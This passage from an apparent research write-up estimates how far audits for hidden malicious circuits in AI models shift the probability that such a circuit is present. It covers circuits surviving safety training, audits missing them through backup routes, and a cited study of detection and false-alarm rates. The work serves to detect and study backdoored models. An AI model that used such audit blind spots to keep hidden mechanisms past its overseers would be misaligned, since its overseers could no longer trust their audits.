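If the auditor starts with a 10% probability that the circuit is present, finding it raises that probability to 86%, while finding nothing only halves it. The last row may be more realistic after safety training, because mechanisms often seem to survive it. In that row, the probability that the circuit is present is still 31% after the audit finds nothing. The audit would have to detect about 95% of surviving circuits to bring this down to 5%.

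Repeating the audit helps only if its errors are independent. With these rates, two independent clean results would lower the probability that the circuit survived from 50% to about 16%. But if the audit missed the circuit because of a backup route, running it again would probably miss it for the same reason. A different kind of test, such as relearning, would be more informative.

The strength of a positive result as evidence depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. Egler and colleagues ran 100 audits on five harmless models, so a 1% rate corresponds to a single false alarm. At a 5% rate, the agent detected 60.1% of malicious cases. If an auditor starts with a 10% probability that a model is malicious, a positive result would raise it to 57% at the 5% rate, compared with 86% at the 1% rate. Five harmless models are too few to tell which rate would apply to a new one.
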